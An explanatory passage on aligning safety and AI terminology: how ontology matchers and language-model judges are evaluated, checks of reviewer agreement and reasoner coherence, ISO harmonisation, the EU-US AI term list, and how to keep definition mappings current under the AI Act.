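- *F1* combines the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

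F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A matcher that proposed all 90,000 pairs would have a recall of 1 and a precision of almost 0. The ordinary average would be about 0.5, but F1 would be below 0.001.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the team. An engineer who reviews all 50 proposals can delete the 20 wrong ones in an afternoon, but won't see the 10 correct matches the matcher missed. Recall therefore matters more than precision if somebody reviews the output, but less if nobody does.

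Easy pairs can also inflate the scores. If 25 of the 40 correspondences join concepts with identical labels and the matcher finds all 25, it has found only 5 of the other 15, or 33%. OAEI (2025) reports this figure as *recall+* for its anatomy task. It measures what a matcher adds to a search for identical labels, so it is the score to look at first when choosing a matcher.

### Embeddings and language models

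'False negative' and 'missed detection' have no words in common, so comparing letters won't bring them together. An *embedding* can. It is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs often compare two embeddings **a** and **b** by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

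The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Embedding only the labels cannot distinguish different meanings of "robustness", because identical labels always have a cosine similarity of 1. Embedding the definitions is better, but two definitions on the same topic can still differ in an important word. For example, "under any circumstances" and "under a variety of circumstances" would probably score as very similar, although no system can satisfy the first.

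Language models can judge such differences, but asking one about 90,000 pairs is slow. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common solution, in which a search picks a few candidates for each concept and a language model chooses among them. The paper's own system uses the model even less, because LogMap decides the clear pairs and passes on only the uncertain ones. The model receives each concept's name, a broader concept and sometimes synonyms, and judges whether the two concepts mean the same thing.

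The tests covered 30 combinations of model and wording on nine biomedical tasks and cost less than $50 in total. The best combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash with synonyms in the question. Among the uncertain pairs, it accepted an average of 82% of the correct ones and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap alone accepted 85% of the correct ones but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones. In most tasks, the model was about as useful as a simulated expert who gets one answer in five wrong. The average F1 for the whole mapping rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, partly because LogMap still decided most pairs by itself.

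Rovai tested something closer to the detector team's problem by asking two versions of a Qwen model to choose counterparts for concepts from the government standard. They got 6 and 7 of 12 questions right, but twelve questions are too few to compare the models. Both wrongly matched "event" with "event", even though one had extra training on the government standard. The Qwen models were small and ran locally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old, so current models may well avoid some of these mistakes. A team can check this with little effort by including ten or so pairs known to share a word but differ in meaning, such as the two senses of "robustness", among those it asks a model to judge.

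### The 2025 results, and what they say about safety terms

The 2025 contest included LogMap-LLM, which is LogMap with a language model as judge, and Agent-OM, which divides the work of matching among language-model agents. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) entered Agent-OM in eight tracks (*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*). Its main version uses commercial models. The table gives F1 scores from Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues.

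| Task | Identical labels only | Best system | Agent-OM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | 0.77 | 0.94 (Matcha) | 0.92 |
| Organising conferences | 0.53 | 0.65 (ALIN) | 0.61 |
| Circular economy | Not reported | 0.65 (LogMap) | 0.60 |
| Tumours in two medical vocabularies, without training examples | Not reported | 0.78 (LogMap-LLM) | 0.21 |
| Equivalence and other relations, average of ten datasets | Not reported | 0.19 (LogMap-Bio) | Not reported |

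Agent-OM's scores on the anatomy and tumour tasks are very different, although both are biomedical. A matcher's score on one pair of vocabularies is therefore weak evidence of how well it will match another.

The last row is the most worrying for the detector team, whose difficult terms mostly overlap without being equivalent. In that track, matchers had to find broader, narrower and overlapping concepts as well as equivalent ones. The task may still be possible despite the low scores, because most of the matchers were built to look for equivalence and the reference lists for products contain mainly overlaps. But the scores suggest that the team should use a matcher to find pairs and have people choose the relation.

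The field's main contest had no track for AI risk or AI safety vocabularies in 2025, and OAEI (2026) lists none for this year. A test for these vocabularies may exist elsewhere, but Bagehorn and colleagues, who link several lists of AI risks at IBM, report no accuracy score for their links.

A matcher's scores on biomedical ontologies probably overstate how well it would do on safety terms. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) explains that people harmonised the two anatomy ontologies by hand, which left many pairs that a simple comparison of labels can find. Nobody has harmonised the vocabularies of machine learning and safety engineering. It is also easier to agree on what a lung is than on what an acceptable risk is. Biomedical ontologies tend to have many synonyms and deep hierarchies, whereas a safety glossary may offer only a term and a sentence.

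Language models might also have seen the biomedical answers during training. Lushnei and colleagues tested this by asking a model to match concepts from one task using only their identifiers, not their names. It did no better than chance, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. It could still have learned from medical textbooks that two names mean the same thing, whereas a model comparing senses of "assurance" would have far fewer textbooks to learn from.

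The closest available test for safety terms is a new OAEI track on defence and security. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60 ontologies, including 15 on cybersecurity and one on risk management. LogMap found no correspondences in 1,006 of the 1,653 ontology pairs it compared. For the track's eight tasks, they preferred pairs with few identical labels, which makes the track a better guide to safety terms than anatomy is. To build the reference lists, they checked by hand the matches that several systems agreed on and some that only one system proposed. The lists omit correct matches that no system found, so recall may look better than it is. The first results were scheduled for the end of September 2026 and are worth checking before the biomedical scores when choosing a matcher for safety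 terms.

### Do the experts agree?

Reference lists and reviewed mappings both depend on people's judgement. OAEI simulates reviewers who make mistakes. On the conference task, the matcher ALIN had an F1 of 0.67 without help and 0.79 with a perfect reviewer. With a reviewer who got 30% of the answers wrong, its F1 fell to 0.57, below its score without help.

The detector team can measure whether its reviewers agree, even though it can't measure their mistakes without knowing the right answers. For example, a machine-learning engineer and a safety engineer could independently judge the matcher's 50 proposals.

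| | Safety engineer accepts | Safety engineer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer accepts | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Machine-learning engineer rejects | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 38 of the 50, or 76%. Some of that would happen by chance. Each accepts 60% of the proposals, so if they had answered at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which makes 52%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

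κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.50.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Some researchers attach labels such as "moderate" to ranges of kappa, but the ranges are conventions. Kappa also depends on how many proposals are good. If each engineer accepted 48 of the 50 proposals and rejected 2 that the other accepted, they would agree on 46, or 92%. The agreement expected by chance would be 92.3%, so kappa would be slightly below 0. The team should therefore keep the table as well as the kappa value.

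A low kappa can mean that somebody was careless, or that the engineers understand a concept differently. To find out which, the team can have both engineers judge the disputed pairs again a week later, without seeing their earlier answers. A careless reviewer will often change the answer. If both repeat their answers and give reasons from their own field, the concept is probably contested, and reviewing more carefully won't resolve the disagreement. The team can also check which terms the disagreements involve. If 9 of the 12 involve "robustness", "safe" or "risk", the definitions of those terms need work. Disagreements scattered across many terms suggest tired reviewers or unclear instructions.

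One version of OAEI's conference reference list records such disagreement by giving each correspondence a score equal to the share of people who accepted it. A simpler version counts any correspondence with at least half of the votes as correct, so a 50–50 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two machine-learning engineers might agree that 'false negative' and 'missed detection' are equivalent because neither has considered that a detector can find an object but draw its box slightly to one side, which can be counted as a false negative.

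### Checking with a reasoner

A reasoner can find some mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose the team declares the EU AI Act's 'risk', which involves only harm, equivalent to ISO 31073's, which can also involve benefits. It then adds two constraints and one example:

1. AI Act risk ≡ ISO risk.
2. AI Act risk ⊑ ∀ has effect.Harmful effect. (An AI Act risk has only harmful effects.)
3. DisjointClasses(Harmful effect, Beneficial effect).
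4. 'Possible early delivery' is an ISO risk. It has the effect 'extra profit', which is a beneficial effect.

Statements 1 and 4 imply that the possible early delivery is also an AI Act risk. Statement 2 then implies that its effect, the extra profit, is harmful. Nothing can be both harmful and beneficial under statement 3, so the reasoner reports a contradiction.

The first three statements cause no contradiction by themselves. The mistake appears only when somebody enters an example, so the team should test each equivalence with a few awkward examples. The constraint that separates harm from benefit is also necessary, because without it the reasoner would infer that extra profit is harmful and report no contradiction.

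The contradiction disappears if the team replaces the equivalence with AI Act risk ⊑ ISO risk, which makes the Act's risks a kind of ISO risk. That may still be wrong, since a harm to somebody's rights could be a risk under the Act without affecting any objective the company has set. In that case the two concepts only overlap. The reasoner can't detect this because the ontology contains nothing about such cases.

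An ontology is *consistent* if its statements can all be true together, which is a weak test. Suppose the team adds a class called 'opportunity', meaning an ISO risk with at least one beneficial effect, while keeping the equivalence. Nothing could belong to this class, but the ontology would remain consistent until somebody added a member to it. An ontology is *coherent* only if every class could have a member.

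In Rovai's comparison of the government standard with HQDM, an expert had recorded 17 correspondences, 13 of them as close matches. When Rovai turned the close matches into equivalences, the merged ontology passed the consistency check, but 100 of the government standard's classes, including 'witness' and 'customer', could no longer have any members. A single correspondence caused this by linking to HQDM's class 'participant', which already could not have any members, like 38 other classes in the published file. Linking to a broader class instead fixed all 100. The team should therefore run the reasoner on each vocabulary alone before merging anything.

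Rovai also counted 218 new subclass relations within the two original vocabularies, such as a claim that an investigation is a kind of state. A mapping is *conservative* if it adds no such relations. A mapping that is not conservative can add claims to a standard that the standard's writers never made. The remedy was to try each correspondence in one direction first, and to restore the equivalence only where the reasoner found no harm. This keeps more of the expert's work than deleting correspondences, and each rejected equivalence comes with an example that shows where the vocabularies disagree.

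Automated reasoners and human reviewers catch different errors. In Rovai's study of building vocabularies, a program compared the broader concepts above each pair and weakened any match that those concepts didn't support. This removed all 526 unwanted subclass relations but left the false friends. Human reviewers removed the false friends but left 73 of the unwanted relations. With both checks, 11 of 12 pairs of vocabularies were coherent and conservative.

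Even then, when Rovai merged three mappings that had each passed separately, the combination failed. The government standard and Brick, a vocabulary for building equipment, use "floor" for different concepts, and the conflict appeared only under the constraints in a third vocabulary. A team that adds a third glossary has to check all three together.

These checks depend on constraints, such as statements that two classes exclude each other. The government standard has 511 classes but no such statements, so someone could add many bad correspondences to it without causing a contradiction. Pileggi ran the AI-Ethics Ontology through two reasoners, but it also lacks them, so the reasoners could not flag its merger of a principle with a requirement.

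### Questions, scanners and substitution

Competency questions test whether the mapping is useful as well as free of contradictions. Someone who didn't build the mapping should write down the expected answers before running the questions as queries. If the query about placing pedestrians within 50 centimetres returns "recall", for example, a link is wrong. For the question about hazards, an engineer can trace ten false negatives from the log by hand and compare the results with the script's.

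A pitfall scanner such as OOPS!, which flagged the missing constraints in AIRO, can also find missing labels, circular hierarchies and synonyms entered as separate classes. It takes minutes to run and needs no knowledge of the subject, but for the same reason it can't detect that two senses of "robustness" differ.

The most direct check on a claimed equivalence is the JTC 1 guide's substitution test, which needs no software. The test is applied to both definitions in the same requirement. If some case meets one version but not the other, the concepts aren't equivalent.

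Suppose a requirement allows at most 350 false negatives among 10,000 pedestrians. In its earlier test, the detector had 400 under the machine-learning definition of "false negative", so it fails. The safety engineers' definition of "missed detection" leaves out the misplaced boxes, which lowers the count to 300, so the detector passes.

The correspondence fails even more plainly for "risk". Suppose a requirement says "The company shall reduce every risk from the vehicle to a tolerable level." Under the AI Act's definition, the company has to make harm less likely or less severe, but under ISO's it might comply by buying insurance.

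"Ego vehicle" and "subject vehicle" pass, because a requirement that the car carrying the detector must stop means the same with either term. The team should try several requirements, including at least one from each half of the project, because some definitions, such as the two of "pedestrian", are interchangeable in one requirement but not in another. Any requirements that fail should be recorded in the correspondence's comment.

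## Agreeing on definitions and keeping a mapping current

Even with forty correspondences recorded, the detector team still has to decide which definition each requirement will use. Its engineers can agree on a definition of "missed detection" in a meeting, because only their project depends on that entry. But only the EU's legislators can change the definition of "risk" in the EU AI Act. To change an ISO vocabulary, the engineers would have to go through their national standards body, and ISO publishes an International Standard only if at least 75% of the voting national bodies approve it.

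### When to merge concepts and when to rename them

The terminology standard for this work is ISO 860, which was last revised in 2007 and which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2021. *Concept harmonisation* means reducing or removing minor differences between closely related concepts. *Term harmonisation* means choosing names for a concept once people agree on it. Terminologists harmonise concepts first, and compare them by their characteristics, not their names.

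If the characteristics are the same, there is nothing to merge, though the names may need attention. ISO gives the example of 'proenzyme'. One medical dictionary defines it as the precursor of an enzyme, while two other reference works define it as an *inactive* precursor. But all three say it becomes active only when something cuts the protein, so the precursor in the first definition must be inactive too. The French 'zymogène' has the same characteristics, so each language can keep its own word. The detector team's 'ego vehicle' and 'subject vehicle' also share the same characteristics, so the team can pick one name and list the other as a synonym.

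If the characteristics differ, somebody has to judge whether the difference matters. The clearest rule is in the 1996 edition, which the current one replaced. In it, ISO tells subject experts to keep several concepts if the differences are relevant and to write one definition if they are insignificant. ISO doesn't give a test of relevance, but the team can judge relevance by its own requirements.

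Suppose the team defines a child-sized pedestrian as anyone under 1.2 metres tall, its supplier uses 1.3 metres, and the detector must find at least 95% of these pedestrians. If it finds 97% of the first group and 97.5% of the second, it passes under either definition, so the two companies can agree on one height and merge the concepts. In the earlier example with a limit of 350 false negatives, the detector failed under one definition and passed under the other, so "false negative" and "missed detection" have to stay separate. The two senses of "robustness" also have to stay separate, and each needs its own name. The team should record which requirements it checked, because the 10-centimetre difference might matter for a later one.

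ISO also advises people to consider beforehand whether they are likely to succeed. Success is more likely in a stable, well-established field with a tradition of standardisation. The 1996 edition lists competing theories, rapid development, philosophical or political questions, and no tradition of standards as conditions that make it less likely. Safety engineering fits the first description and AI safety research fits the second almost perfectly, so the team can expect quick agreement on 'braking distance' and very little on 'AI alignment'. ISO warns that giving up on the concepts and agreeing only on the terms "will only lead to misunderstandings".

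### One definition of trustworthiness

In December 2018, an advisory group of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, began listing how standards committees used "trustworthiness" and similar words. The group held seven online meetings by the following September, with a little over 20 people at each, and one two-day meeting with 24 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). It called twice for contributions, and a task force of eight reviewed them. The group then used what the contributions had in common to write a single definition of trustworthiness, which is about meeting stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be verified.

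Reaching agreement meant keeping the definition general. It has no fixed list of characteristics, which would presumably have been much harder to agree on. In the vocabulary that followed in 2022, ISO/IEC kept more than one definition of some characteristics, for different fields. One entry for 'integrity' is about data that nobody has altered without authority, and another is about accuracy and completeness. If a faulty radar records wrong distances in a log that nobody tampers with, the log has integrity in the first sense but not in the second.

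The advisory group asked JTC 1's subgroups to use the definition as guidance but didn't require them to adopt it. Outside JTC 1, Raza and colleagues built their evaluation framework for language models on the definition, and the EU and the US took several other definitions from the same vocabulary.

Drafting one sentence took less than a year, but the larger task has gone slowly. The advisory group also wanted an ontology of trustworthiness, and JTC 1 set up a permanent working group in November 2019. By October 2026, that group had 124 members from 20 countries. Its overview of the main concepts had reached the draft that countries vote on, but the ontology was still at an early stage. The group had also created a subgroup to look for vocabulary gaps between its own projects.

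### The EU-US list

In 2023, experts from the EU and the US produced a list of 65 AI terms for the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum the two sides had set up in 2021. They hoped that common terms would reduce compliance costs and help with international standards, though they didn't aim for complete harmonisation. For many terms, the list gives an EU definition, a US definition and the final one, so readers can see what each side gave up.

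For "safety", the EU column had the definition by Amodei and colleagues, about accidents in machine learning, and the US column had ISO/IEC's, about danger to life, health, property or the environment. The experts kept ISO/IEC's, which removed a sense that many AI safety researchers use. For "robustness", they agreed on the term but not on the concept. The final entry combines ISO/IEC's technical definition with the European expert group's robustness "from a social perspective", and a system could easily have one without the other.

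The final definition of "attack" is an action that targets a learning system "to cause malfunction". This wording seems to have narrowed the term by accident. The EU text described *model inversion*, in which somebody uses access to a model to work out what was in its training data. A model can reveal its training data while working normally, so the EU's example arguably falls outside the agreed definition.

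The experts set aside another 41 terms, including "risk", "harm" and "artificial intelligence", because legislators or other institutions were still defining them. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the list doesn't define risk, even though it is about the risk-based approach to AI.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council invited comments for the second edition, in April 2024, and received 34 contributions. Its six experts amended 24 terms and added 13, for a total of 78. Four of the additions had been on the pending list, but "risk" and "harm" were still missing. Another 24 of the original terms attracted no comments, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus, though with so few contributions it could equally mean that nobody had found time to review them.

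A third edition of the list looks unlikely. PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis from a Polish research institute, predicted that the council would become less important. The European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community!* now describes the council as "no longer active" and gives 30 September 2026 as the closing date for the community's website. The list was never binding, and it borrowed from law, with the second edition taking its definition of "deep fake" from the AI Act. It is still convenient for comparing EU and US wording, but citations should give the edition.

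### AIRO and VAIR in the Data Privacy Vocabulary

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) is a W3C community group's machine-readable vocabulary for describing how organisations handle personal data. The developers of the AI risk ontology AIRO and its companion vocabulary VAIR noticed that their concepts overlapped with DPV's and raised this in the group. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the members agreed to extend DPV to AI and divide it into modules. They then used concepts from AIRO and VAIR to create modules for AI and the AI Act, and to expand the existing technology and risk modules. This was the first time the group had incorporated a major outside vocabulary.

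DPV is no longer limited to personal data, and the AI concepts are spread across several modules instead of one small package. The developers still publish AIRO and VAIR separately because a vocabulary with a single purpose is simpler to reuse. They count the group's acceptance as a further check on quality. Acceptance is some evidence of quality, but the developers took part in the group's discussions, so the check wasn't independent.

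By July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues had found only two studies that reuse AIRO through DPV, one of them the Eticas risk taxonomy, far fewer than reuse it directly. The main benefit of using DPV is probably upkeep, because a standing group keeps revising it. But similar concepts now exist in both AIRO and DPV, and they may diverge, so a mapping should record which one it links to. W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, the specification of DPV's AI module, helps by listing the sources for its concepts, including dated editions of two ISO/IEC standards.

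### Standards under the AI Act

Definitions matter more when they have legal effects. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on *harmonised standards* for the details. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the Act and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the listing gives the standard "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. The EU has long used such standards for product safety, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that it had never used them to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

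ISO and IEC already had AI standards that Europe could adopt. But Soler and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, found that these concentrate on risk to the organisation rather than to the people the Act protects. Their work led Golpayegani and colleagues to separate consequences from impacts in AIRO.

A company that follows such a standard could estimate that unfair rejections by its hiring software will cost little in fines, accept the risk and never assess what happens to the applicants. A mapping should therefore record the two kinds of risk assessment as overlapping, not equivalent.

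The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that JTC 21, the responsible European committee, had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. The only reason the newsletter gives is the specific European context, but the difference the JRC found is probably part of the reason.

Writing separate standards takes time. Shortly after the Act's adoption, the Joint Research Centre described the work as slower than expected and said committee members often struggled to agree even on what to work on. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS noted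 that the measures also removed stages before publication, which several committee members warned could undermine consensus. At a later meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

As of October 2026, the deadline had passed but the full set had not appeared. Any mapping between a term in the Act and a term in one of these standards is therefore provisional. CEN-CENELEC's draft report *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* should make the mapping easier, because it covers the standards' key terms and how the standards relate to one another and to the Act. The report is only informative, so following it won't give a company presumption of conformity.

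### Whether to insist on agreement

One argument against forcing agreement is that a shared definition can hide a dispute. Suppose the detector team agrees that "safe" means "with acceptable risk", without specifying who decides which risks are acceptable. The engineers will stop arguing about the word, but they may still disagree about whether pedestrians have a say, and they will probably discover this only when somebody has to approve the vehicle.

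Definitions also cost some people money and leave others unprotected, so it matters who writes them. If a harmonised standard defines adequate robustness loosely, manufacturers save on testing and the people near their products bear the risk. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI Act's standards were being made. It had already questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. JTC 21 has looked into this itself. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a survey from spring 2025 that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. That is a good response rate, but a survey of participants can't reach people who never got to take part.

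The best argument for agreeing on a definition is that someone will choose one anyway. If a requirement uses the word "robust" and the glossary lists five senses, whoever writes the test will pick one, perhaps the one the detector passes. An agreed definition at least makes the choice visible, so that others can object before the test. It also saves every reader of a test report from having to work out which sense the writer meant.

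These arguments apply to different situations. A profession can leave "robustness" unsettled for years, and premature agreement might harm it, but a project needs one definition to decide whether its vehicle passes the fog test. The team should insist on a single definition wherever people must decide something together, as in a requirement, a contract or the main claim of a safety case. Elsewhere it can keep several senses, each with a label. Zhao's plan for separating the two meanings of *anquan* is similarly gradual. If an engineer's objection to a definition is overruled, the entry should still record it, because it may turn out to be right.

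### How mappings age

Definitions change even after people agree on them. Golpayegani and colleagues developed AIRO while the AI Act went from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final text of July 2024, and while ISO and IEC published new standards. When ISO 31073 replaced an older risk vocabulary, the developers only had to update their source references, but when ISO/IEC 22989 came out, they revised their AI concepts and definitions. A 2023 standard on AI risk management required no changes because it relied on definitions they already used.

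When legislators dropped some uses from the Act's list of high-risk systems, VAIR's developers kept those purposes in the vocabulary to make it more comprehensive. A purpose that appears in VAIR may therefore not be on the Act's list.

Then an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 changed the Act again. For AI built into products that other EU laws already cover, the high-risk obligations now start on 2 August 2028, according to Dhiman, eight months later than for systems on the list of high-risk uses. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI practices involving child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented. A mapping from early 2026 could have every definition right but still give the wrong dates and omit the newly banned practices. It is best to keep dates in a separate field so they can be updated without changing the definitions.

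| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new document replaces the source, but the definition stays the same | ISO 31073 replaces an older vocabulary | Update the source reference |
| The dates change, but the concept doesn't | The EU postpones the high-risk obligations | Update the date field |
| The concept covers different cases | The Eticas entry on leaks of personal data now includes business secrets | Create a new entry, retire the old one and recheck its correspondences |
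| Nobody maintains the source any more | The EU-US list | Keep the definition and mark it as unmaintained |

### A maintenance procedure

Each entry needs an identifier that stays the same when people rename the concept or move the file. A number works better than a word, because "missed-detection" becomes misleading once the team prefers another term. Permanent web addresses like AIRO's can redirect to wherever the files are. The identifier should change only when the concept covers different cases. For example, a team's first definition of "missed detection" might include boxes drawn too far to one side, and a later one might exclude them, reducing the count for the same detector from 400 to 300. If both definitions have the same identifier, the next report will wrongly show a 25% improvement.

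Each definition also needs the edition and date of its source, and the mapping as a whole needs numbered versions. Golpayegani and colleagues logged their changes to AIRO but didn't release successive versions, because they wanted the first stable release to match the final Act. That was reasonable for a research project, but anyone who used AIRO in 2022 now has to search the log to find out which definitions applied. Recording sources also saves time when one of them is amended. If 12 of the team's forty correspondences cite the Act, the team can search for those 12 and check them carefully in two to six hours, instead of spending up to 20 hours on all forty.

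The mapping should have a named owner and a deputy, because a spreadsheet that one engineer maintains may be abandoned when that engineer changes jobs. The convenor of JTC 1's trustworthiness group announced his resignation just before its September 2026 meeting, and the call for a successor won't open until spring 2027, but the group can carry on because it has other officers and 124 members.

The owner reviews the affected entries whenever one of these things happens:

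- A source has a new edition, an amendment or a correction.
- The team adds another vocabulary.
- A requirement or the operating conditions change, for example because the vehicle no longer has a driver.
- A review, a test or an accident investigation turns up two people who used a term differently.

A yearly check is still necessary, because an undated reference can change without anyone announcing it.

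Nobody should delete an old entry. An investigator who opens the vehicle's safety case after a crash in 2031, for example, will need to know what "missed detection" meant when the engineers signed it. The owner should mark the entry as retired, keep its definition, and add the date, the reason and a link to whatever replaced it. If one concept became two, the entry should link to both so the reader can choose, because an automatic redirect would be wrong for some of the documents that cite the old entry.
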